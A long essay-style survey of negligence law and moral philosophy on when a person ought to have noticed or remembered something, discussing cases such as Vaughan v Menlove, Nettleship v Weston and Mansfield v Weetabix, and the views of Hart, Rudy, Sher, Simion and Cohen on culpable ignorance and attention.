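The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to show the caution of a prudent man, and they found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, because he should not be held responsible for the misfortune of lacking "the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal answered that this would give the courts no rule, since people's judgement is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He said juries had always managed to apply the standard of the prudent man.

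The University of Western Ontario lecture notes *Vaughan v. Menlove* treat the case as establishing that the law may hold people to a standard they cannot meet. The facts give this little support, because Menlove seems to have noticed the danger and gone ahead anyway. He had heard the warnings, and nobody showed that he was unable to understand them. One judge thought he had his insurance in mind when he decided to take the risk.

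His lawyers also argued that he had no duty to show any particular degree of prudence because, unlike a carrier, he had not made a contract. The judge who mentioned the insurance replied that everyone takes on a duty to use his own property without injuring other people's. Menlove's duty therefore did not depend on any special role. It required him to act as a prudent man would have, and Tindal thought it well known that badly stacked hay can catch fire.

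In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether to compare a learner driver with a normal learner or with a qualified driver. Mrs Weston was learning to drive with a friend, Mr Nettleship. According to e-lawresources' *Nettleship v Weston*, he told her to straighten the wheel after a bend, but she panicked, mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post. He fractured his knee. She argued that the court should expect less of learners, and she may have driven no worse than a normal learner would have. The court compared her with a qualified driver. Lord Denning said that the standard "eliminates the personal equation", as quoted in PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*. A later judgment, vLex's *Hinkson v Holder*, records that she was liable for half of the damages.

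Nettleship knew that his friend couldn't drive well, so the result is awkward if legitimate expectations decide what a person must do. The High Court of Australia once accepted, in *Cook v Cook*, that a passenger who volunteers to supervise a driver he knows to be unskilled cannot hold her to the normal standard. In 2008 Chief Justice Gleeson observed that most people who supervise learners are probably friends or relatives doing it for nothing, which makes the relationship look less special than *Cook* suggested. In any case, Goldberg could distinguish what Nettleship predicted from what he was entitled to demand. The difficulty doesn't arise for a pedestrian, who has not agreed to supervise anybody and can reasonably demand the same care from every driver.

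### Illness, childhood and special skill

Mr Tarleton, the lorry driver in *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another*, was in much the same position as the lifeguard with failed sight. He had a malignant insulinoma, a tumour that lowered his blood sugar until his brain was short of glucose, and he did not know it. He failed to take a bend and crashed into the Mansfields' shop. In 1997 the Court of Appeal decided that he had not been negligent (the judgment was reported in 1998).

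According to e-lawresources' *Mansfield v Weetabix*, Lord Justice Leggatt reasoned that the court should compare Tarleton with a reasonably competent driver who did not know that he had, or might have, a condition that impaired his driving. Ignoring the condition would impose strict liability, which does not depend on fault. An earlier decision, *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), was harsher and held that a driver remains liable if he keeps some control of the vehicle, however imperfect. The court in *Mansfield* doubted that decision and saw no reason to treat gradual illnesses differently from sudden ones, provided that the driver was unaware of his condition.

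Under Leggatt's test, we compare the lifeguard with a competent lifeguard whose sight has also failed without her knowing it. That lifeguard would have missed the swimmer too. The test still refers to a reasonable person, but it gives that person the defendant's disability, so in practice it is close to an individual standard.

It matters that the lifeguard did not know her sight was failing. Pullar (2019), who compares the leading English cases, says that courts relax the standard only if the defendant was not reasonably aware of the impairment. A lifeguard who knows that she cannot see should not be on duty. If she does not know, the question is whether she should have noticed. One could ask something similar about Tarleton, who had been involved in two minor incidents earlier that day, though his illness presumably made it harder for him to tell that anything was wrong.

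Courts have been less forgiving of mental illness. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with schizophrenia poured petrol over himself during an argument at his nephew's home and set himself alight. He died, and his nephew was seriously burned trying to stop him. The trial judge held that the man was not liable if illness had removed his rational motivation. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 12KBW, the medical experts had meant that he lacked rational control of his actions, not physical control, and he would have escaped liability only if his act had been wholly involuntary.

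*How mad must you be, not to be responsible for your actions?* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2015) highlights Lord Justice Vos's question of whether any principle requires the law to excuse someone who falls short of the required standard partly because of a medical problem. The court evidently found none that applied in this case.

Pullar thinks the decision is inconsistent with *Mansfield*. Neither man could control what he did in the way an ordinary person can, and the only remaining difference is that one illness was physical and the other mental, which the judges in *Dunnage* themselves said was irrelevant. A defender of the decision can reply that the uncle's mind was still directing his actions, but this helps little when the failure is one of noticing, because nobody notices or overlooks things voluntarily. Asking whether the lifeguard's failure was involuntary would therefore not distinguish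 her from her inattentive colleague.

The courts openly lower the standard for children according to their age. They reason that having less sense and caution than an adult is characteristic of childhood, not peculiar to the particular child. This assumes that we already know which kinds of people there are, since a loss of rational control might equally be characteristic of severe schizophrenia. Peter Cane, a legal scholar whom Pullar discusses, thinks it fair to expect adults to correct their deficiencies. Pullar answers that childhood is a natural deficiency too, and nobody expects children to correct theirs. Childhood still differs from schizophrenia in that everyone has been a child and has benefited from the lower standard.

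The standard is higher for professionals. The law compares a doctor with an ordinary skilled person "exercising and professing to have that special skill", and a junior doctor's inexperience is no excuse. This standard applies to someone because of the work she has undertaken. The radiologist therefore has to notice the shadow when she is reading the X-ray for a patient, but probably not when she sees it at her friend's kitchen table.

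If a professional knows more than her colleagues, the extra knowledge counts against her. According to a judgment quoted in *Professional to use Skilled Persons Ordinary Care*, the professional test establishes how much a person *ought* to know, so it does not protect somebody who actually knew of a danger that an ordinary practitioner would have missed. Manwaring finds the same asymmetry in English driving offences, where special knowledge can count against a driver but ignorance cannot help him. These rules concern what a person already knows, so they don't imply that an exceptionally gifted radiologist has to notice more than a competent one.

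### Principle or convenience

Tindal's reasons in *Vaughan* were largely practical. A jury can imagine a prudent man more easily than it can measure a defendant's intelligence. The Western Ontario notes add that an objective standard makes the law more predictable and helps injured people get compensation. These practical reasons may explain why courts allow for age, which is easy to prove, but not for poor judgement, which anybody could claim to have. They do not explain the difference between *Mansfield* and *Dunnage*, because medical evidence was available about both men and both claimants had suffered a loss.

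Lord Denning gave another practical reason in *Nettleship*. He said the learner was not morally at fault, but she was insured and the risk should fall on her. Pullar objects that this reasoning first decides who should pay and then looks for liability. Insurance also can't explain the whole pattern of decisions, because the same road traffic legislation required cover for lorries and the Mansfields still lost their case.

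Pullar thinks negligence law is fundamentally about fault. This view fits *Mansfield* and the rule for children, but to make it fit the other cases, Pullar has to attribute *Nettleship* to compulsory insurance and treat *Dunnage* as a mistake. The view is therefore more convincing as a proposal for reform than as an account of what the courts have done, and Pullar also proposes legislation that would let judges exclude certain mentally ill defendants from liability.

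Criminal law is no more consistent. Manwaring finds that courts judging negligence make no allowance for a driver's lack of skill, but do allow for a serviceman's training and experience. In a case about an injured cat, the court took account of the age of a fifteen-year-old girl who had left the decision about treatment to her father. One possible explanation is that the law allows for whatever defendants cannot control. Writers including H. L. A. Hart have favoured allowing for personal incapacities, but in a harassment case the court refused to allow for the defendant's schizophrenia, partly because doing so would have left a great many victims unprotected.

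The courts therefore seem to follow no single principle, and they often choose between the individual's own abilities and a normal person's according to the standard's purpose. In negligence, that purpose is to decide who bears a loss, and somebody has to bear it even when nobody could have done better. Denning could make Mrs Weston pay without contradicting his view that she was not morally at fault. This limits what the cases can contribute to the argument from "ought implies can". When a court holds somebody to a normal person's standard, it may be deciding only that he should bear the loss, not that he ought to have noticed what he could not.

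A more useful idea comes from the law of duress, a defence for people who commit crimes under threat. In *Bowen* (1997), the Court of Appeal said that juries deciding how firmly a defendant should have resisted could allow for characteristics such as age, serious physical disability and recognised mental illness, but not for mere timidity. Manwaring explains that people in these categories must tend to be easily threatened, but that this tendency cannot define the categories. Otherwise one could always put the most timid people in a category of their own.

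A similar rule would keep kinds of noticer from being narrowed to a single person. George could not claim to belong to a kind of people who cannot believe women, because that kind is defined by the failure in question. Blindness would be allowed, since an optician can establish that the lifeguard has lost her sight without asking whether she notices drowning swimmers. If blindness does count, she did not have to notice anything about the swimmer from her chair.

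However, the rule does not fully exclude prejudice. We could establish from the professor's opinions that he is a racist, without mentioning the hands he overlooks, and then treat racists as a kind. We need another reason to refuse him that excuse, and the obvious one is that his students are entitled to a teacher who pays attention to all of them. Goldberg gives this sort of reason, but Simion had hoped to explain the professor's failure without it.

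## When a person can be blamed for not noticing

People who say "you should have noticed" are usually blaming someone, unlike the court that made Mrs Weston pay. Philosophers disagree about when such blame is justified, and they often discuss two everyday lapses.

Randolph Clarke's wife asks him to pick up milk on his way home. He starts thinking about a philosophical problem in a paper he is writing and comes home without the milk. In George Sher's example, a mother called Alessandra leaves her dog, Sheba, in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She has often done this, and it has never taken long. This time, a row about misbehaviour and punishment takes hours to sort out, and she forgets about Sheba, who loses consciousness from the heat.

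Neither of them chose to forget, but Clarke and Sher think both are to blame. Greenberg discusses both cases in *But What Does that Say About Me?* and thinks blame is inappropriate, because a conscientious person might make the same slip on an off day.

### The argument that hardly anyone is to blame

Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy have defended versions of an argument on which Clarke and Alessandra are almost certainly blameless. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, sets it out using Rosen's example of a surgeon. She orders type B blood for a type A patient because she is mistaken about his blood type, and she is mistaken because she did not double-check his chart, as standard practice requires. The argument runs roughly as follows:

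1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. People are directly to blame only for what they directly control, and nobody directly controls what she is ignorant of.
3. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for neglecting some earlier precaution against it, such as checking the chart.
4. But people usually neglect such precautions out of ignorance too. The surgeon forgot that she needed to check, so the first three steps apply again to her forgetting.

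The regress stops only where the person knew she was doing wrong. Suppose the surgeon knew that she was forgetful, realised that she ought to ask a colleague to remind her about the chart, and didn't bother. She would be to blame for that, and therefore for what followed. If she never had such a thought, she is blameless. Rosen concludes that all blame must start from an *akratic* act, one that goes against the person's own judgement of what she ought to do.

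He also thinks we are rarely, if ever, justified in believing that anyone has acted akratically, because people who seem to act against their better judgement may have changed their minds just beforehand. So we are rarely justified in blaming anybody for anything. According to Rudy, Levy accepts this general scepticism too, though Zimmerman does not explicitly endorse it.

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that the second step depends on people being unable to believe things at will. The surgeon could decide to open the chart, but she could not decide to believe the right thing about her patient's blood.

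### Tracing blame to an earlier fault

Explaining blame by an earlier, knowing fault is called *tracing*. *Blaming for Unreasonableness* (Ayars, 2021) gives the example of a driver who takes a mind-altering drug to relieve the boredom of a long journey and then hits a pedestrian he has not noticed. The driver is to blame for recklessly taking the drug, and so for not noticing the pedestrian.

Tracing is harder when the earlier fault is less dramatic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John works at a fitness centre. He presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Perhaps he threw away the centre's instruction booklet without reading it. On the sceptical view, this makes him blameworthy only if he knew at the time that he ought to read it and realised that he might otherwise be ignorant of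 something important. Few people think this way when they throw away a booklet.

Sometimes there is no earlier fault. Rudy describes Jill, who is baking a cake for her son's birthday party. She rings the other parents to ask about allergies, and one of them, Rob, tells her that his daughter is severely allergic to nuts. Jill turns to other tasks, forgets, and puts nuts in the cake, and Rob's daughter goes into anaphylactic shock. Jill is not especially forgetful, so it was reasonable to rely on her memory. She could have painted a warning sign above the oven or asked her husband to text her every ten minutes, but a prudent person would not normally do either. If blame requires a neglected precaution, Jill is blameless for the girl's reaction.

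Another of Rudy's cases concerns noticing rather than remembering. Paul comes home to find his wife on the sofa with red, watery eyes, and fails to notice that she has been crying. He had no obligation that morning to do anything to sharpen his perception. The inattentive lifeguard may be in the same position. If it had occurred to her on the way to work that she was too upset to watch the water, we could trace her failure to her decision to go on duty anyway. If it never occurred to her, the sceptic has to excuse her, which seems hard to accept.

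### Hart's two questions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered another justification for blame, in reply to lawyers who thought that punishing negligence meant punishing people without fault. As Greenberg reports, Hart held that a person who causes harm without thinking can still be at fault if he had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law required, and a fair opportunity to use them. The mental capacities include remembering what one has to do and telling dangerous situations from harmless ones.

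His view comes down to whether the person fell below the standard and whether he could have met it with the capacities he had. The judges in the haystack case asked only the first question.

The English manslaughter case of *Adomako* shows how the questions differ. *Could've known better* (Greenberg 2024) describes how an oxygen tube came loose during an operation. An alarm sounded, and the anaesthetist, Adomako, spent several minutes trying to find out what was wrong without checking whether the tube was still connected. The patient died. One expert witness said that a competent anaesthetist should have recognised the signs within fifteen seconds, which answers Hart's first question. The answer to the second depends on facts about Adomako himself. Hart thought we should say that a man "could not have helped it" if, for example, his memory was defective, but not simply because he failed to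 think.

Philosophers who apply this idea to moral blame are called *capacitarians*. Rudy develops it through an account of control, on which a person has direct control over something if she has the abilities needed to make it happen and a fair opportunity to use them. These include the abilities to remember and notice things, and to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A person can directly control things other than actions, so on this account Paul had direct control over whether he noticed his wife's red eyes. The second step of the sceptical argument is therefore false.

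A person can then be to blame for her ignorance in two ways. It may be the foreseeable result of neglecting a precaution she had the abilities and opportunity to take, or it may result directly from her failure to use an ability to remember or notice. The surgeon's ignorance is of both kinds. She could not have remembered a blood type she had never looked up, so Rudy traces that ignorance to her failure to check the chart. But she could have remembered to check the chart, and she is directly to blame for forgetting, even though she never knowingly did wrong. She would be more to blame if she had.

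The table applies Hart's two questions to some familiar cases and adds a version of the surgeon's in which she is exhausted.

| | Ought to have noticed or remembered? | Had the capacity and a fair opportunity? | To blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive lifeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lifeguard with failed sight | Yes, by the standard of a normal lifeguard | No capacity | No |
| Surgeon on her third twelve-hour shift in a row | Yes | No fair opportunity | No |
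| Sharp-eyed sunbather | Disputed | Yes | Only if he ought to have noticed |

Capacity and opportunity alone cannot make a person blameworthy for not noticing something, because something else has to determine what the person ought to have noticed. A colleague who overheard Clarke's wife could have remembered the milk as easily as Clarke, but nobody would blame the colleague for not buying it. A duty could determine what a person ought to notice, or Simion could say that it depends on what a properly working mind would have taken in. Capacitarians can therefore give both duties and capacities a role without choosing between Simion and Goldberg.

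Rudy also combines his account of control with the principle that "ought" implies "can", and concludes that people have obligations to notice and remember things, but only when they have this kind of control. If so, the lifeguard whose sight has failed had no obligation to notice the swimmer. The exhausted surgeon seems to have had no obligation to remember the chart either, since control includes a fair opportunity. This is hard to accept, because it is more natural to say that she should have remembered and that her exhaustion excuses her. Someone can accept Rudy's view of blame without holding that every excuse also removes the obligation.

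### Whether people can avoid a risk they are unaware of

A sceptic might reply that a person cannot take precautions against a risk if she is unaware of it, and that it is unfair to blame her for not doing what she could not do. Greenberg argues that this reply relies on an ambiguity. It could mean either of two things:

- Nobody can do both at once: be unaware of a risk and take precautions against it.
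- Anyone who is unaware of a risk lacks the ability to take precautions against it.

The first claim is true but doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion. Nobody can both deliberately refrain from taking precautions and take them, yet this doesn't excuse people who deliberately refrain. The sceptic's argument depends on the second claim, which is false. Someone engrossed in television may not realise that dinner is burning, but she could have saved the pan if she could have worked out what the smell from the kitchen meant.

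Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, who oppose criminal liability for negligence, challenge their readers to "try thinking of what you are not thinking of, but should be!" Greenberg thinks this relies on the same ambiguity. Alexander and Ferzan might add that by the time the person acts, she can no longer become aware of the risk. Greenberg compares this to the excuse of a friend who decides not to leave in time for a concert and then says that nobody can blame him, because he can no longer get there. His ability to leave earlier obviously matters. But the friend made a deliberate choice, and a sceptic may think that this is what makes him blameworthy. So the comparison shows that earlier abilities can be relevant, but not that an unused ability to notice is enough for blame.

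In Levy's version of the argument, it is fair to blame someone only if we could reasonably have expected her to do better, and we can reasonably expect people to do only what they can see a reason to do. While Alessandra was absorbed in the trouble at school, nothing in her mind prompted her to think about the car. Greenberg lists Levy among the philosophers misled by the ambiguity. But even if Alessandra was able to remember Sheba, it might still have been unreasonable to expect her to do so.

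In later work, Levy allows that the relevant belief need not be conscious, as long as the person can easily retrieve it. This makes it easier to blame Alessandra, who still knew where she had left Sheba even though she wasn't thinking about it. It does less to support blaming the inattentive lifeguard, who had no belief about the struggling swimmer to retrieve. If direct blame requires this kind of awareness, people may be more blameworthy for forgetting something than for never having noticed it.

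### Telling an unused capacity from a missing one

Rudy assumes that a normal adult who forgets something, as Clarke forgot the milk, had the capacities to remember it and a fair opportunity to use them, unless there is evidence against this. He compares this assumption to the view that we should trust what speakers tell us unless we have reason for doubt. In the surgeon's case, the evidence might be that a neurological disease has damaged her memory, that she nearly always forgets the chart, or that she was exhausted when she forgot it. A record of forgetting would not automatically excuse her, since she might then have a duty to ask for reminders.

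People judge one another roughly this way, but a good record proves less than it seems to. Santiago Amaya and John Doris discuss a parent who unexpectedly takes over the day-care run from her spouse. She forgets the baby asleep in the back and drives straight to work. She had always remembered when it was her turn, and Amaya and Doris take this as a reason to expect her to remember now. But she had planned those trips in advance, so her record doesn't settle whether she had the capacity to remember after a sudden change of plan.

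That objection comes from Rudy himself, who gave up his earlier view in 2019, writing as Fernando Rudy-Hiller. He was responding partly to work on *vigilance* by Samuel Murray, who has also written about it with Manuel Vargas. Murray defines vigilance as a disposition to become consciously aware of considerations that give one sufficient reason to act or refrain from acting. Clarke seems to have lacked vigilance on his way home, since he knew about the milk but did not think of it when he needed to. Murray holds that the capacity for vigilance is enough for the kind of control that blame requires.

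Rudy-Hiller replied that to be blamed, a person must also be aware that she risks forgetting or overlooking something, and know how to prevent it. Otherwise, he argues, she has no reason to be especially vigilant. He thinks the parent is blameless because she had never made this mistake before and was entitled to rely on her memory. On his revised view, the lifeguard has less of an excuse, since she presumably knows that she can miss a swimmer when her mind wanders, and knows how to turn her attention back to the water. But if she must also realise that her mind is wandering at that moment, the most distracted people will have the best excuse.

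Greenberg explains that Joseph Raz holds people responsible for the results of their powers of rational agency (their abilities to respond to reasons), even when those powers malfunction. This lets Raz avoid asking whether a person could have escaped a particular lapse. He makes exceptions when sleep or drugs blocked the powers, or when the task was outside the person's "domain of secure competence", the range of things she can do without excessive effort. A driver who forgets to check his brakes and hits the car in front is responsible, unless something like the onset of dementia had made remembering extremely difficult. Raz thinks people have an interest in accepting responsibility for such lapses, because doing so affirms that they are competent.

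Raz still has to say which tasks lie within a person's secure competence. Greenberg illustrates the difficulty with a rugby player who succeeds with 90 per cent of her kicks at goal but often misses from near the touchline. Ori Herstein suggests counting only what falls within a person's stable rate of success. But the parent's success rate depends on whether we count all day-care runs or only those that follow a sudden change of plan. Raz seems to face much the same question as Hart about which circumstances count.

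### What a lapse says about a person

Even if Clarke could have remembered, it isn't obvious why his failure reflects badly on *him*. Andrew Simester argues that Hart never explains this. In Simester's view, a person must have the relevant capacities to be open to blame, but having them is not a reason to blame her. Marcia Baron replies that Hart doesn't need a further reason, because people who do wrong are to blame unless they have an excuse.

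Greenberg sides with Simester because of the American case *State v Williams* (1971). A Native American couple did not take their infant son to a doctor for an infected tooth, which became gangrenous and led to his death. They thought it was only toothache, and they feared, probably with some reason, that the authorities would take him away. They had sought medical care for him before, so they seem to have been able to recognise when he was ill. The courts found them negligent, but Greenberg does not think they were culpable.

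Stephen Garvey contrasts the Williamses with an imaginary couple, Sam and Tiffany, who are rich, well educated and so busy planning a party that they don't realise how ill their child is. Greenberg points out that self-absorption might make the danger as hard for this couple to see as it was for the Williamses. But unlike the Williamses, Sam and Tiffany did not care enough about their child. On this view, a person is culpable for a lapse only if she meets Raz's conditions and the lapse shows ill will or too little concern for others. So Clarke and Alessandra are blameless, assuming they did care.

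A capacitarian could say instead that the Williamses lacked a fair opportunity. Greenberg objects that this explains nothing unless we know what makes an opportunity fair. The objection is reasonable, but the threat of losing a child is the kind of pressure that might make an opportunity unfair.

Ayars presents a case that challenges the view that blame requires a lack of concern. Marie, an engineer, is about to test a bridge by placing weights on it. She always closes a bridge when she thinks a test is too risky, and the evidence that this test is too risky is extremely clear. But the day is sunny, which makes disasters harder to imagine, and she misjudges the risk. The bridge collapses and kills a pedestrian. Ayars thinks Marie is to blame because she reasoned badly when she was able to reason well, even though she cared about people's safety.

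Not every unused capacity matters in this way. In another of Ayars's examples, a cheerleader called Sarah is strong enough to catch a teammate and has often done so, but this time her muscles fail. Sarah could and should have caught her teammate, yet she doesn't seem morally at fault. Ayars therefore counts only *rational* capacities, which are capacities to recognise reasons and adjust one's beliefs and desires to them. Memory often works more like Sarah's muscles, because someone who resolves to remember something must then hope that it comes to mind at the right time. If Clarke forgot the milk because he thought it unimportant, that would be a rational failure, but if he took the errand seriously and it slipped his mind, he is probably not to blame.

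This explains why people find Marie easier to blame than Clarke, but it leaves many cases of noticing unclear. Ayars deliberately sets lapses of attention aside. Attention responds to reasons better than memory does, since the lifeguard could have turned back to the water as soon as she saw that she ought to. But her mind may have drifted to the quarrel without her judging that it mattered more than the swimmers.

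### Ignorance caused by a mental disorder

Sher gives another explanation of why a lapse is attributable to the person. He holds that someone who fails to recognise that she is acting wrongly, despite having evidence of it, is responsible if her failure falls below some applicable standard and her own "constitutive attitudes, dispositions, and traits" caused it. This would excuse a person whose ignorance resulted from a concussion, but not one who is habitually careless.

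McChesney and Doucet (2019), in *Culpable Ignorance and Mental Disorders*, object that Sher's condition implies that some people are blameworthy when they should be excused. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder can keep someone from noticing what matters, depression can impair concentration, and an autistic person may find it harder to recognise that somebody is upset. These conditions involve lasting features of a person's mind, so on Sher's view the ignorance they cause is culpable. But if a friend forgot your birthday, you would probably stop resenting it once you learned that she was clinically depressed.

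Sher could try to exclude traits that people do not endorse in themselves. McChesney and Doucet reply that many lazy and thoughtless people also wish they were different, and that this doesn't excuse them. Many autistic people regard autism as part of their identity and take pride in it, so this exclusion would not apply to them.

McChesney and Doucet also do not think that people with mental disorders are incapable of moral responsibility. Someone with bipolar disorder may be to blame for a lapse between episodes. If tracing is sound, a person may also be to blame for a lapse that she could have foreseen and prevented with medication, though perhaps not if the medication was too expensive or had very unpleasant side effects.

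Their own view is that ignorance is culpable when it reflects a lack of moral concern. This seems right about the depressed friend, who may care about you as much as ever, but it has the same difficulty with Marie as Greenberg's view does.

Capacitarians have a different problem, because these disorders usually make noticing harder, not impossible. Hart's second question is whether the person *could* have met the standard, and she may have been able to, but only with much more effort than other people need. Rudy can allow for this, because he thinks a person lacks a fair opportunity when something, such as extreme mental fatigue, makes it excessively difficult to use her abilities. If fatigue counts, depression presumably can too. But then the prejudiced professor may have the same excuse, unless capacitarians can explain why his difficulty is different.

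## Which facts must be noticed when attention is limited

Hart's second question was whether a person could have noticed what she missed. When a scene contains more than she can take in at once, her abilities do not determine which facts she had to notice.

### Three sectors out of twelve

Suppose a lifeguard divides the water into twelve sectors and can check three of them properly in one ten-second sweep. She can choose her three in (12 × 11 × 10) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 220 ways. Each sector appears in 55 of these, so nothing about her ability favours one sector over another.

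The principle that "ought" implies "can" doesn't help much in deciding which sectors she must check. Suppose she ought to check each of sectors 1 to 12. If these duties combine, she ought to check all twelve in a single sweep, which she can't do. At least nine of the duties must therefore be dropped, but the principle doesn't determine which ones. One could keep all twelve by denying that they combine, but then she would fail in nine of them every ten seconds, however well she did her job.

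Now add some details about the water. The figures are invented.

| Sectors | What is there | Swimmers in trouble per 1,000 sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 9 | Bright inflatables, a noisy ball game, a surfing class | 2 in each sector |
| 7, 11 and 12 | A rip current, the end of the breakwater, deep water in the sun's glare | 20, 15 and 10 |
| The other six | Quiet shallows | 1 in each sector |

If the lifeguard checks the most conspicuous sectors (2, 5 and 9), she covers 6 of the 57 emergencies. If she checks the most dangerous ones (7, 11 and 12), she covers 45. She could check all twelve in four sweeps, but the rip current would then go unwatched for thirty seconds at a time, and she would do better to check it more often than the shallows. Over a longer period she can check more sectors, but she still has to choose how often to check each one.

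Everyone would tell a lifeguard to choose which sectors to watch by how dangerous they are, because her job is to keep people from drowning. It is much less obvious how the sharp-eyed sunbather should divide his attention, although he can see the same twelve sectors.

Inference raises the same problem. In *The Epistemology of Attention*, Saint-Croix (2024) discusses a scene from the film *12 Angry Men*. One witness in a murder trial says he heard the accused threaten to kill the victim, and heard the body fall a moment later. Another says she saw the killing through the last two cars of a passing train. The jurors have agreed that a train takes about ten seconds to go by, and one of them realises that it must have been roaring past the first witness's window when he claims to have heard the threat. All twelve jurors had heard both testimonies, but eleven hadn't put them together. Even twenty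 pieces of testimony form 190 pairs, most of which would be uninformative.

### Choosing by ease

In her article on the duty to believe, Simion says that a person who cannot take in everything within reach starts with a *disjunctive* obligation to take up one manageable set of facts or another. The lifeguard's obligation would have 220 alternatives, and she could meet it by watching three stretches of empty shallows.

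Simion (2024) narrows the choice in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators* by ranking facts and counting only the most easily available ones as the person's evidence. In vision, these are the facts in the centre of the visual field, and the brightest and clearest ones. This seems right for Alice and her table, but it gives the wrong answer for the lifeguard, because the ranking selects the inflatables, the ball game and the surfing class.

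Simion could say that the ranking determines only what evidence the lifeguard has at a given moment, and that other norms govern where she should look. That distinction is reasonable, but those other norms would then determine most of what a lifeguard has to notice.

The ranking also depends on which way a person is already facing. The prejudiced professor looks at the white students, so their hands are in the centre of his visual field and the Black students' hands are nearer the edge. If enough white students raise their hands, those hands might fill his quota before any others are counted. Simion compares him with other people of his cognitive type to set his prejudice aside, but an unprejudiced person looking in the same direction would find the same hands easiest to see. To criticise the professor, Simion would have to say that he should have looked round the room, which the ranking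 doesn't require.

Williamson raised a different worry for Simion, that too many facts may be *equally* available. Simion thinks that differences in distance, timing, complexity or brightness will usually break the tie, but she accepts that they may not for very simple truths of arithmetic. It is no harder to see that 2 + 3 = 5 than that 3 + 4 = 7, and there are far more such truths than anyone can think about at once. In these cases, she says, "other normative constraints" must break the tie. A person will have an all-things-considered obligation to attend to a certain range of sums, and the easiest ones within that range will be their evidence.

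This concession also affects Simion's account of evidence. On a dull day with nobody making a noise, the lifeguard's twelve sectors might look much alike, and her job would have to break the tie. Her job would then help to determine where she ought to look and, on Simion's account, what evidence she has. That is in tension with Simion's aim of explaining evidence without appealing to practical or moral considerations.

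### George and the colours

McGrath pressed a related objection. In *Epistemic Oughts of Attention*, Simion describes a doctor, Anna, who tells her colleague George that she has the flu. George is prejudiced against women's medical expertise, so he doesn't attend to what she says and goes on believing that she is well. Suppose he spends the time doing mathematical problems in his head and noting the exact shades of the things around him. He has taken in plenty of facts, so if he only has to take in *enough* of them, he seems to have done nothing wrong. But if it matters which facts he takes in, perhaps the reason is moral or practical.

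Simion replies that it matters which facts he takes in, and that ranking facts by their availability explains why. Anna is speaking to him, so her words are among the facts most available to him, whatever else he is thinking about. If the sums and colours were more available and used up all his capacity, he would be justified in keeping his earlier belief. Simion says the same would be true of her if somebody spoke to her while writing a philosophy paper took up all her attention. She might be rude not to listen, but her beliefs would be no less justified.

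She makes an exception if the speaker is her child asking for lunch. In that case she should have arranged things so that the child's words were among the facts most available to her. This seems to be because she is the child's parent.

The inattentive lifeguard's case is similar. Simion allows people to "zone out" if this means attending to what is in their own minds, and the lifeguard was going over a quarrel. If the quarrel took up all her capacity, the swimmer may not have been part of her evidence. Simion can still say that the lifeguard should have kept her mind on the water, but would have to explain this in the same way as the child's lunch.

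### Cohen: only what one attends to

Stewart Cohen's simpler solution is that a person ought to believe something only if she has sufficient undefeated evidence for it *and* is attending to it. If she hasn't considered a matter, she isn't required to have any view on it.

In a passage that Simion quotes, Cohen asks readers who don't know him well whether he has a sister. Before he asked, their evidence supported only suspending judgement, but it would be absurd to call them irrational for not having done so. Likewise, someone who reads that a cold front is crossing the upper Midwest, but is too rushed to think about Chicago, isn't irrational for failing to conclude that it is cold there. Cohen contrasts this with action. If only one course of action is permissible, a person has to take it, because she can't avoid all the alternatives. With beliefs, she can also have no attitude at all.

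Simion reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. A person can attend to only a limited number, *n*, of propositions at once.
2. "Ought" implies "can".
3. Everyone has sufficient undefeated evidence for more than *n* propositions.
4. So it is false that a person ought to attend to everything for which she has sufficient evidence.
5. If she ought to believe something, she ought to attend to it, at least minimally.
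6. So it is false that she ought to believe everything for which she has sufficient undefeated evidence.

The conclusion contradicts Simion's principle that if there is sufficient undefeated evidence for something, one ought to believe it. She rejects the second and third premises.

She argues against the second with a pair of cases from the philosopher Brian Talbot. In one, Duke discriminates against people of other races but could stop. In the other, his racism is so deep in his character that he has never been able to stop. He seems to owe his victims an apology in both cases. By the same reasoning, George ought to give up his belief that Anna is well, even if his prejudice makes him unable to.

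Simion argues against the third premise that people have less evidence than Cohen assumes, because to have evidence a person must appreciate, in some sense, how one thing supports another. For example, when Simion reads her eight-year-old daughter a famous paper on a technical principle in epistemology, her daughter gets no evidence about that principle.

This second reply is weaker than it seems. On Simion's account, a person's evidence includes no more than she can take up at one time, so the third premise is false almost by definition. But Cohen could restate his argument in terms of the facts that a person could easily take up one by one, and there are certainly more than *n* of those.

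Even then, the argument would show only that nobody has to believe *everything* within reach. As Simion points out, there might still be some things a person has to pay attention to. Cohen needs a separate reason to think that requirements to believe begin only once a person is paying attention, and his best one is the example of his sister.

But in that example, Cohen's readers had no view about his sister, whereas George already believed that Anna was well. One could agree with Cohen about questions that a person has never considered and with Simion about questions on which she already has a view. Simion's view would then apply to the inattentive lifeguard, as it does to George, because she presumably believed that everybody was safe.

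Simion ends her paper by concluding that "ought" does not imply "can" in ethics, epistemology or anywhere else. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that people only have to notice a humanly manageable set of facts, because her only reason for that limit is that people can't do more. She has to mean that human limits reduce what a person must notice but a person's own prejudices do not, which is her distinction between the abilities of a kind and those of an individual.

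### Taking a view and looking further

In *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, Flores and Woodard suggest that merely taking a stance on a question may give a person a duty to gather some evidence about it. In one of their examples, Claire gets all her nutrition news from a single source that tends to promote fads. It recommends putting a spoonful of coconut oil in her coffee. The advice happens to have scientific support, but Claire doesn't check. Flores and Woodard expect us to trust her less on nutrition once we know this, and they treat such losses of trust as a sign that she has broken an epistemic norm.

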